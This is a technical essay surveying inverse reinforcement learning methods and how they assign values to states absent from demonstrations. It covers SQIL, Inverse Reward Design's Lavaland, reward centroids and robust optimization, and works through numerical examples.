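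Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) worked with real users in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. They object that ReQueST keeps the user waiting through a long, computationally intensive cycle, and that the resulting agent may still be unsafe in use. In their method, DROPJ, a person spends a few minutes driving a racing car in a simulator that the system has learned from recordings, where crashes are allowed because they do no real harm. The person then compares pairs of short clips from these drives, says which is better, and can add that the other was unsafe, for instance because the car drove onto grass.

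They report that having users drive took much less computation than other ways of generating clips and could also improve the car's performance. Comparisons worked better than other feedback, and the safety reasons could make the car safer, or make it favour whichever aspect of safety the user stressed. Sometimes this made the car slower or less safe in other ways.

DROPJ uses the Boltzmann formula to learn from comparisons between two clips instead of two routes. The designer turns each answer into a target probability. One of the paper's settings is 0.75 for an ordinary preference and 1 for a preference based on safety. A target of 0.75 is met when the better clip's return is higher by log 3, or about 1.1, and a target of 0.95 when it is higher by about 2.9. A target of 1 can never quite be met, so training keeps widening the gap until something else stops it. The severity assigned to a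 crash therefore comes from the designer's choice of target and the length of training. Maximum-likelihood estimates for unvisited states had the same problem.

The cause in both cases is the type of question. Asking someone whether she would rather enter X or stay out has the same likelihood as watching one trip where the detour loses no reward. If she answers with the same noise, telling a reward of −10 from one of −1,000 takes about 66,000 answers. A question about a risk can separate them with far fewer. Suppose the learner asks whether she would prefer a certain loss of 5 or a 1% chance of X. If X has a reward of −10, the gamble loses 0.1 on average and she will nearly always take it. If X has a reward of −1,000, the average loss is 10 and she will nearly always refuse. At β = 1, one refusal favours −1,000 by about 130 to 1. If her answers were free of error, five such questions would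 locate a loss anywhere between 10 and 10 million to within a factor of two.

Such questions pose the same kind of gamble as Amin and Singh's, but without the danger. They also state the probability, so the learner doesn't have to guess what the demonstrator believes about the risk. It still has to allow for her dislike of risk, which it can check by asking about different probabilities.

The answers are only as reliable as her ability to imagine the state and her willingness to say what she would really do. When nothing is at stake, she may claim that no money could compensate for a 1 in 10 million chance of death, even though she risks death by crossing the road to buy better bread. We can check her answers against her conduct if she has faced similar risks, but otherwise there may be no check. A patient in 1700 could have answered a question about ether only after somebody explained what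 it did, and the answer would have depended on the explanation.

The learner must also be able to describe the state. ReQueST and DROPJ build their simulators from recordings of past events, so if no recording contains a crash, any simulated crash is a guess. The user may then be judging a picture that leaves out what makes a real crash terrible.

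## Treating unvisited states as bad, neutral or unknown

Sometimes a learner has no precautions to observe, no second environment and nobody to ask, but to choose between routes it still needs a value, or a range of values, for every state on them. If the programmer doesn't supply a value, it will depend on the software. A table of rewards that starts at zero gives every unvisited state a reward of zero, and a neural network gives each one whatever value results from its training.

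### Bad by default

A learner that only has to repeat a task loses little by assuming that everything outside the demonstrations is bad. If the woman gets to work by the street, a robot that keeps to the street gets there too. Lazzati and colleagues note that such a reward function, which gives 0 to every action she takes and −1 to every other, always fits the behaviour of a perfect optimiser.

Pessimism also corrects a bias in planning. Suppose a learner estimates the values of a hundred untried routes, all worth 0, with random errors of about 1. The route with the highest estimate will seem to be worth about 2.5, and the learner will choose it. Algorithms that learn from a fixed set of recordings therefore often give no credit to options that the recordings cover poorly. Lazzati and colleagues use the same idea to find reward functions that, with high probability, make the expert's behaviour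 exactly optimal, though their pessimistic algorithm needs more data.

The convention helps most when the learner makes mistakes. Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to learn from demonstrations, copies the demonstrated action in each demonstrated state without considering where that action leads. One small mistake can take the learner to a state just outside the demonstrations, where it has no demonstrated action to copy and is more likely to make another mistake.

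In *SQIL*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) propose a remedy that doesn't require the learner to infer rewards. The learner gets a reward of 1 for taking a demonstrated action in a demonstrated state and 0 for anything else. It then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the actions that earn the most reward in the long run, which in an undemonstrated state are the ones that lead back to the demonstrations. In practice, the algorithm stores the demonstrations with a reward of 1 and adds the learner's own experiences with a reward of 0, even when they match the expert's. More of them match as the learner improves, so the algorithm draws half of each training batch from the demonstrations to preserve the incentive.

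They tested the method on four video games and three simulated control tasks. In the racing game, they placed the learner's car at right angles to the track, a position that never appears in the demonstrations. Across the tasks, the method did better than behavioural cloning and about as well as GAIL, a more complex method that trains a second network to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's.

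However, the rule treats all undemonstrated states alike. Suppose a robot has strayed from the woman's route and can get back in two steps past the beehives or in five along a quiet lane, neither of which she ever used. With a discount factor of 0.9, the way past the hives is worth 0.9²/(1 − 0.9), or 8.1, and the lane is worth 5.9, so the robot will usually go past the hives.

### Zero by default

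Most of what people never do doesn't matter to them. A person may never have walked down most of the streets in their city, and a learner that assumed those streets were all bad would be wrong about nearly every one.

Ng and Russell's first algorithms include an optional penalty on the total size of the rewards, meant to favour neutral states by keeping most rewards at zero unless the demonstrations require otherwise. This penalty works against their other rule, which separates the demonstrator's behaviour from the alternatives as far as possible. In a simplified version with a plain route and a route through X, where the detour itself loses no reward, a negative reward x for X separates the routes by |x|. If the penalty is 0.9 per unit of reward, the score is 0.1 × |x|, and the best x is the lowest value the learner allows. If the penalty is 1.1 per unit, the score is −0.1 × |x|, and the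 best x is 0, even though the demonstrations are the same.

Whether a default reward of 0 is neutral also depends on the rewards of the states around it. In the walk to work, each street has a reward of −1. If the learner gives a reward of 0 to a courtyard that the woman could not reach, a robot that can climb the wall will prefer the courtyard to the streets she uses every day. If the learner had first added 1 to the rewards it inferred, which doesn't change how routes of equal length compare, the same default would make the courtyard as good as a street. In SQIL, a reward of 0 discourages the learner because demonstrated steps earn 1.

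A learner can start with a distribution of rewards centred on zero instead of a single value of zero. A common choice gives every reward between −1 and 1 the same probability. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that this prior makes some behaviours more likely than others before the learner has seen any demonstrations.

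Their example amounts to two rooms. An agent in the first room can stay or move to the second, where it can do either of two activities but cannot leave. If it cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present, it should stay in the first room only if staying has a higher reward than both activities in the second. Each of the three rewards is equally likely to be the highest, so the learner assigns a probability of one third to the agent staying. A third activity in the second room would reduce this to a quarter, just as drawing more routes through X on the map raised the expected number of visits.

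Lazzati and Metelli replace this prior with one under which every deterministic policy is equally likely, and then average the reward functions that fit the demonstrator's behaviour. For a demonstrator who never errs, the average, or centroid, is 1 for the action she takes in each state she visits and 0 for the other actions there. In an unvisited state it is 1/A for every action, where A is the number of actions. This is the average reward an action would earn if one of the A actions were right and each were equally likely to be the right one.

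Suppose A is 5, the street is closed, and a robot can only wait at the corner or enter the yard. Waiting earns 0 a step, because the woman never waited at the corner. The yard earns 0.2 a step, so the robot goes in, even though the woman's avoidance of the yard was evidence against it.

Their theorems for noisy demonstrators assume that the demonstrator visits every state. The algorithms give any state missing from the data a reward equal to the logarithm of a small threshold, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. This is the lowest reward they can assign, −4.6 with a threshold of 0.01 and −6.9 with a threshold of 0.001. An unvisited state therefore gets a middling value if the learner assumes a perfect demonstrator and the worst possible value if it assumes a noisy one.

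### The designer who never thought of lava

A learner can also keep many candidate reward functions and plan with all of them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to rewards that a person writes down. In its example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass where possible. She expects grass and dirt but doesn't think of lava. When the robot meets lava, its terrain detector produces a meaningless classification, and the robot may drive into it.

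Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward function that Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. They assume that she probably wrote one that leads to good behaviour in the training world, meaning the places she had in mind. Let w be a candidate set of weights for her true preferences, and let φ record how much of each terrain the robot crosses, on average, when it follows her written reward in the training world. The probability of w is then proportional to

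prior probability of w × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w),

where β measures how good she is at designing rewards, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the reward functions she could have written. The training world contains no lava, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero in every term. The learner's belief about lava therefore stays at its prior, as it did for the yard behind the locked gate.

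In one approximation, the robot treats Alice's written reward as β demonstrations of the behaviour that reward produces, and runs inverse reinforcement learning on them. A better designer gets a larger β, but none of the demonstrations goes near lava, so even a perfect designer's reward function would give the robot no evidence about lava.

The robot then samples sets of weights from its distribution and plans cautiously. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to do this, such as maximising the worst-case reward of each state or trajectory, or comparing each state's reward with that of a reference point.

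Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the approach in a grid world called Lavaland. A robot that took the written reward literally drove through the lava, while the cautious robot went round it. The cautious robot also avoided the lava in a harder version, where it had no lava detector and saw only raw measurements that varied with the terrain. In another test, one sensor read some squares as grass while another read them as the target. The two sensors had always agreed in training, so the robot could not tell which one mattered to Alice, and it went to a target on which both agreed.

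The robot had learned nothing about what lava does, so it would presumably have avoided a bed of flowers too if Alice had never mentioned flowers. But unlike a learner that assigns a low reward to unfamiliar terrain, it can distinguish terrain that Alice dislikes, such as grass, from terrain it has no evidence about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with this kind of uncertainty can ask for help instead of staying away.

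### A shortcut that saves 1

When a learner plans with a distribution over rewards, its choices still depend on what that distribution contains. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut through X that saves 1. The robot believes that X has a 99% chance of being harmless, with a reward of 0, and a 1% chance of being catastrophic.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) notes that maximising expected reward under such a belief is equivalent to planning with the mean reward function. If a catastrophe has a reward of −1,000, the mean reward of X is −10, so the shortcut is worth 1 − 10 = −9 and the robot stays out. If the robot's model allows no reward below −5, the mean is −0.05, so the shortcut is worth 0.95 and the robot goes through.

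Both robots may have watched the same demonstrations, and both are 99% sure that X is harmless. They act differently only because their programmers allowed different ranges of rewards. The break-even point is a worst reward of −100. As the comparison of −10 with −1,000 showed, even tens of thousands of trips without a visit would hardly help the learner decide whether the worst reward is above or below −100.

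A more cautious planner has a different break-even point. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) proposes a method that maximises

λ × expected return + (1 − λ) × average return in the worst cases.

The user chooses λ and the share of cases that count as worst. The method exactly solves small problems with known dynamics, and *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends it to continuous problems with unknown dynamics. The table shows how the robot would score the shortcut; staying out always scores 0.

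| What the robot maximises | Worst allowed reward is −5 | Worst allowed reward is −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return (λ = 1) | 0.95 | −9 |
| Half expected return, half the worst 5% of cases | 0.48 | −104 |
| Only the worst 5% of cases | 0 | −199 |
| Only the worst 1% of cases | −4 | −999 |

A robot that considers only the worst 1% of cases stays out in both columns, but it would also stay out if the worst possible reward were −2. It would go through only if its programmer had ruled out rewards below −1.

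A statistical bound on loss can leave out the catastrophe. *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, 2020) develops bounds on how much worse a policy might be than the best one when a learner infers the rewards from demonstrations. One kind uses value at risk, a measure from finance, which is the loss that a policy has a given probability of not exceeding. If X is harmless, the shortcut is the best route and taking it loses nothing. Since X is 99% likely to be harmless, a 95% bound on the loss is 0, while a 99.5% bound is 999.

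Sampling can have the same effect. If a robot draws 50 reward functions at random from its belief and plans for the worst one, there is a 61% chance that X is catastrophic in none of the 50.

Removing the limit on rewards is not a solution either. Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which every policy then has an infinite worst-case loss. This can happen with the courtyard behind the wall because the woman's behaviour is no evidence about its reward. Without a limit, there is no maximum to what a robot could miss by staying out or lose by going in, so the worst case gives it no reason to prefer either choice. Lazzati and Metelli therefore describe a limit as necessary for worst-case methods, but the record of behaviour does not determine what the limit should be.

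### What blanket avoidance costs

A learner that avoids every unvisited state can do nothing new, even when people would welcome it. It would not use a bridge that opened after the demonstrations were recorded, and if it had learned surgery from the records of 1700, it would not use ether.

How much a learner gives up by following a rule against unvisited states depends on how finely its model divides the world into states. If a state includes the date, every state tomorrow is new, and the rule forbids everything the robot could do then. If a state includes only the type of surface, a new cobbled street with a hole in it counts as visited once the demonstrator has used any cobbled street. Standing still can also break the rule, because a robot that stops in the middle of an unfamiliar road is in an unvisited state.

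Avoidance also prevents the learner from finding out that a state is harmless. If a catastrophe is valued at −1,000, entering X once has an expected loss of 9. But if X never changes and proves harmless, the robot can use the shortcut on every later trip. With ten more trips to come, the expected gain from those trips is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. This exceeds the loss, so entering X is worthwhile even though it would not be for a single trip.

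This calculation holds only if −1,000 covers the whole loss. If the catastrophe also prevents everything the robot and the people around it might do later, the loss grows with the length of the future, just as the benefit of exploring does. Ten more trips would then not justify the risk.

### Does the learner ever get there?

The default would matter little if the learner never had to use it. Lazzati and colleagues define the feasible set without reference to what the expert would do outside the support, because they consider it "irrelevant since those states will never be reached".

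This is right for a robot that starts where the woman starts, has the same streets and abilities, and carries out its plan without error. The robot also needs to choose correctly among equally good policies. For example, the reward function that gives zero to everything is feasible, and under it a policy that stays on the street and one that goes through the yard are both optimal.

A robot in these conditions also has little need for a reward function, since it could copy the woman. It needs inferred rewards mainly in new states, where it can no longer rely on staying in the states she visited.

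Even when a robot follows the demonstrator's route, errors can take it to states she never visited. If each step has a 1% chance of a slip that leads to an unvisited state, the robot has a 63% chance of at least one such slip in a hundred steps. SQIL addresses this problem, which is why a learner might need values for unvisited states even when its task is only to imitate. Returning to the demonstrated states is reasonable if the way back is safe.

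In a new environment, the learner may have no demonstrated route to return to. Lazzati and Metelli consider a learner that must act where the dynamics, starting point or constraints have changed. Reward functions that fit the expert equally well can then imply different behaviour. They report that, in earlier experiments, methods that pick one of these functions arbitrarily often failed to generalise, and that planning for the worst of them can be too conservative. As a compromise, they propose using the centroid of these functions.

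The test used 10-by-10 grids with the effect of the arrow actions reversed, so that "left" moved the agent right. The resulting policy resembled one that tries to reproduce how often the expert took each action in each state. It went to states the expert had visited, repeated the expert's actions there, and treated all visited states as equally important. This is sensible if the expert would still want those actions repeated. The simulations compared the policies with each other and not against a known true reward, so they do not show whether the default value for unvisited states was good.

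Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, score each reward function by how close the expert's return under it comes to the best possible return, instead of sorting reward functions into feasible and infeasible. They prove that a learner cannot efficiently estimate the feasible set in very large worlds, even with helpful assumptions about their structure, but can efficiently decide which reward functions score well.

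The score doesn't solve the problem of unvisited states. If the yard is worth −2 or less, the woman loses nothing by going round it, so values of −3 and −1,000 for the yard both get a perfect score.

The framework also restricts every reward to the range from −1 to 1. To include a catastrophe of −1,000, the learner has to divide all rewards by 1,000, so a street has a reward of −0.001. If it then accepts any reward function under which the woman loses at most 0.01, some of them will have her wasting the equivalent of ten streets every morning. To rule these out, the learner needs a much stricter threshold for everyday losses, which will presumably require more data.

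Demonstrators with different knowledge can reduce the number of unvisited states. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that each demonstrator is imperfect but that the learner knows a limit on how much return that demonstrator gives up. They keep only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within her limit.

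A new demonstrator is certain to narrow this set if her limit is low enough and she spends enough of her time in states and actions that the others never used, because she would be wasting that time if all the reward lay where the others had been. For example, if the earlier demonstrators covered 100 state-action pairs and she spends 20% of her time elsewhere, her limit must be below 0.2/100, or 0.002, on a scale where all the rewards add up to 1.

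The test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that were shortcuts to other squares. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal and ignored the others. Error was measured as the return the truly best policy would lose under the inferred reward. The average error was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with twenty. A maximum-entropy method that assumed noisy choices stayed near 0.55, because it treated nineteen demonstrators' ignorance of a portal as a lack of interest in it. A learner that stayed within any one demonstrator's support would have missed the opportunity to use 19 of the 20 portals.

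They ran a similar test with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to calculator tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one tool correctly and made dummy calls in place of the others. In 70% of cases on average, the trained model rated a correct answer above one with at most one mistake, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy method. A model that rated every answer equally would have scored 50%.

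Neither test included a danger that the demonstrators avoided. The normalisation also rules out negative rewards, so the worst state in a grid can only have a reward of 0. The method's optional penalty discourages reward functions that make unobserved actions look optimal, which brings back the assumption that actions that nobody took are worse.

The dispute is hardest to settle when the learner can do things no demonstrator could. Lazzati and Metelli's new environments have the same states and actions as the old ones, and the imperfect demonstrators act in the same world as the learner. A robot that can climb the courtyard wall cannot learn about the courtyard by combining the experience of people who could not climb it. Lavaland is closer to this case, because nothing the robot learned from contained lava. That robot did well by avoiding the lava, but a robot equally cautious about a harmless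 courtyard would never use it.
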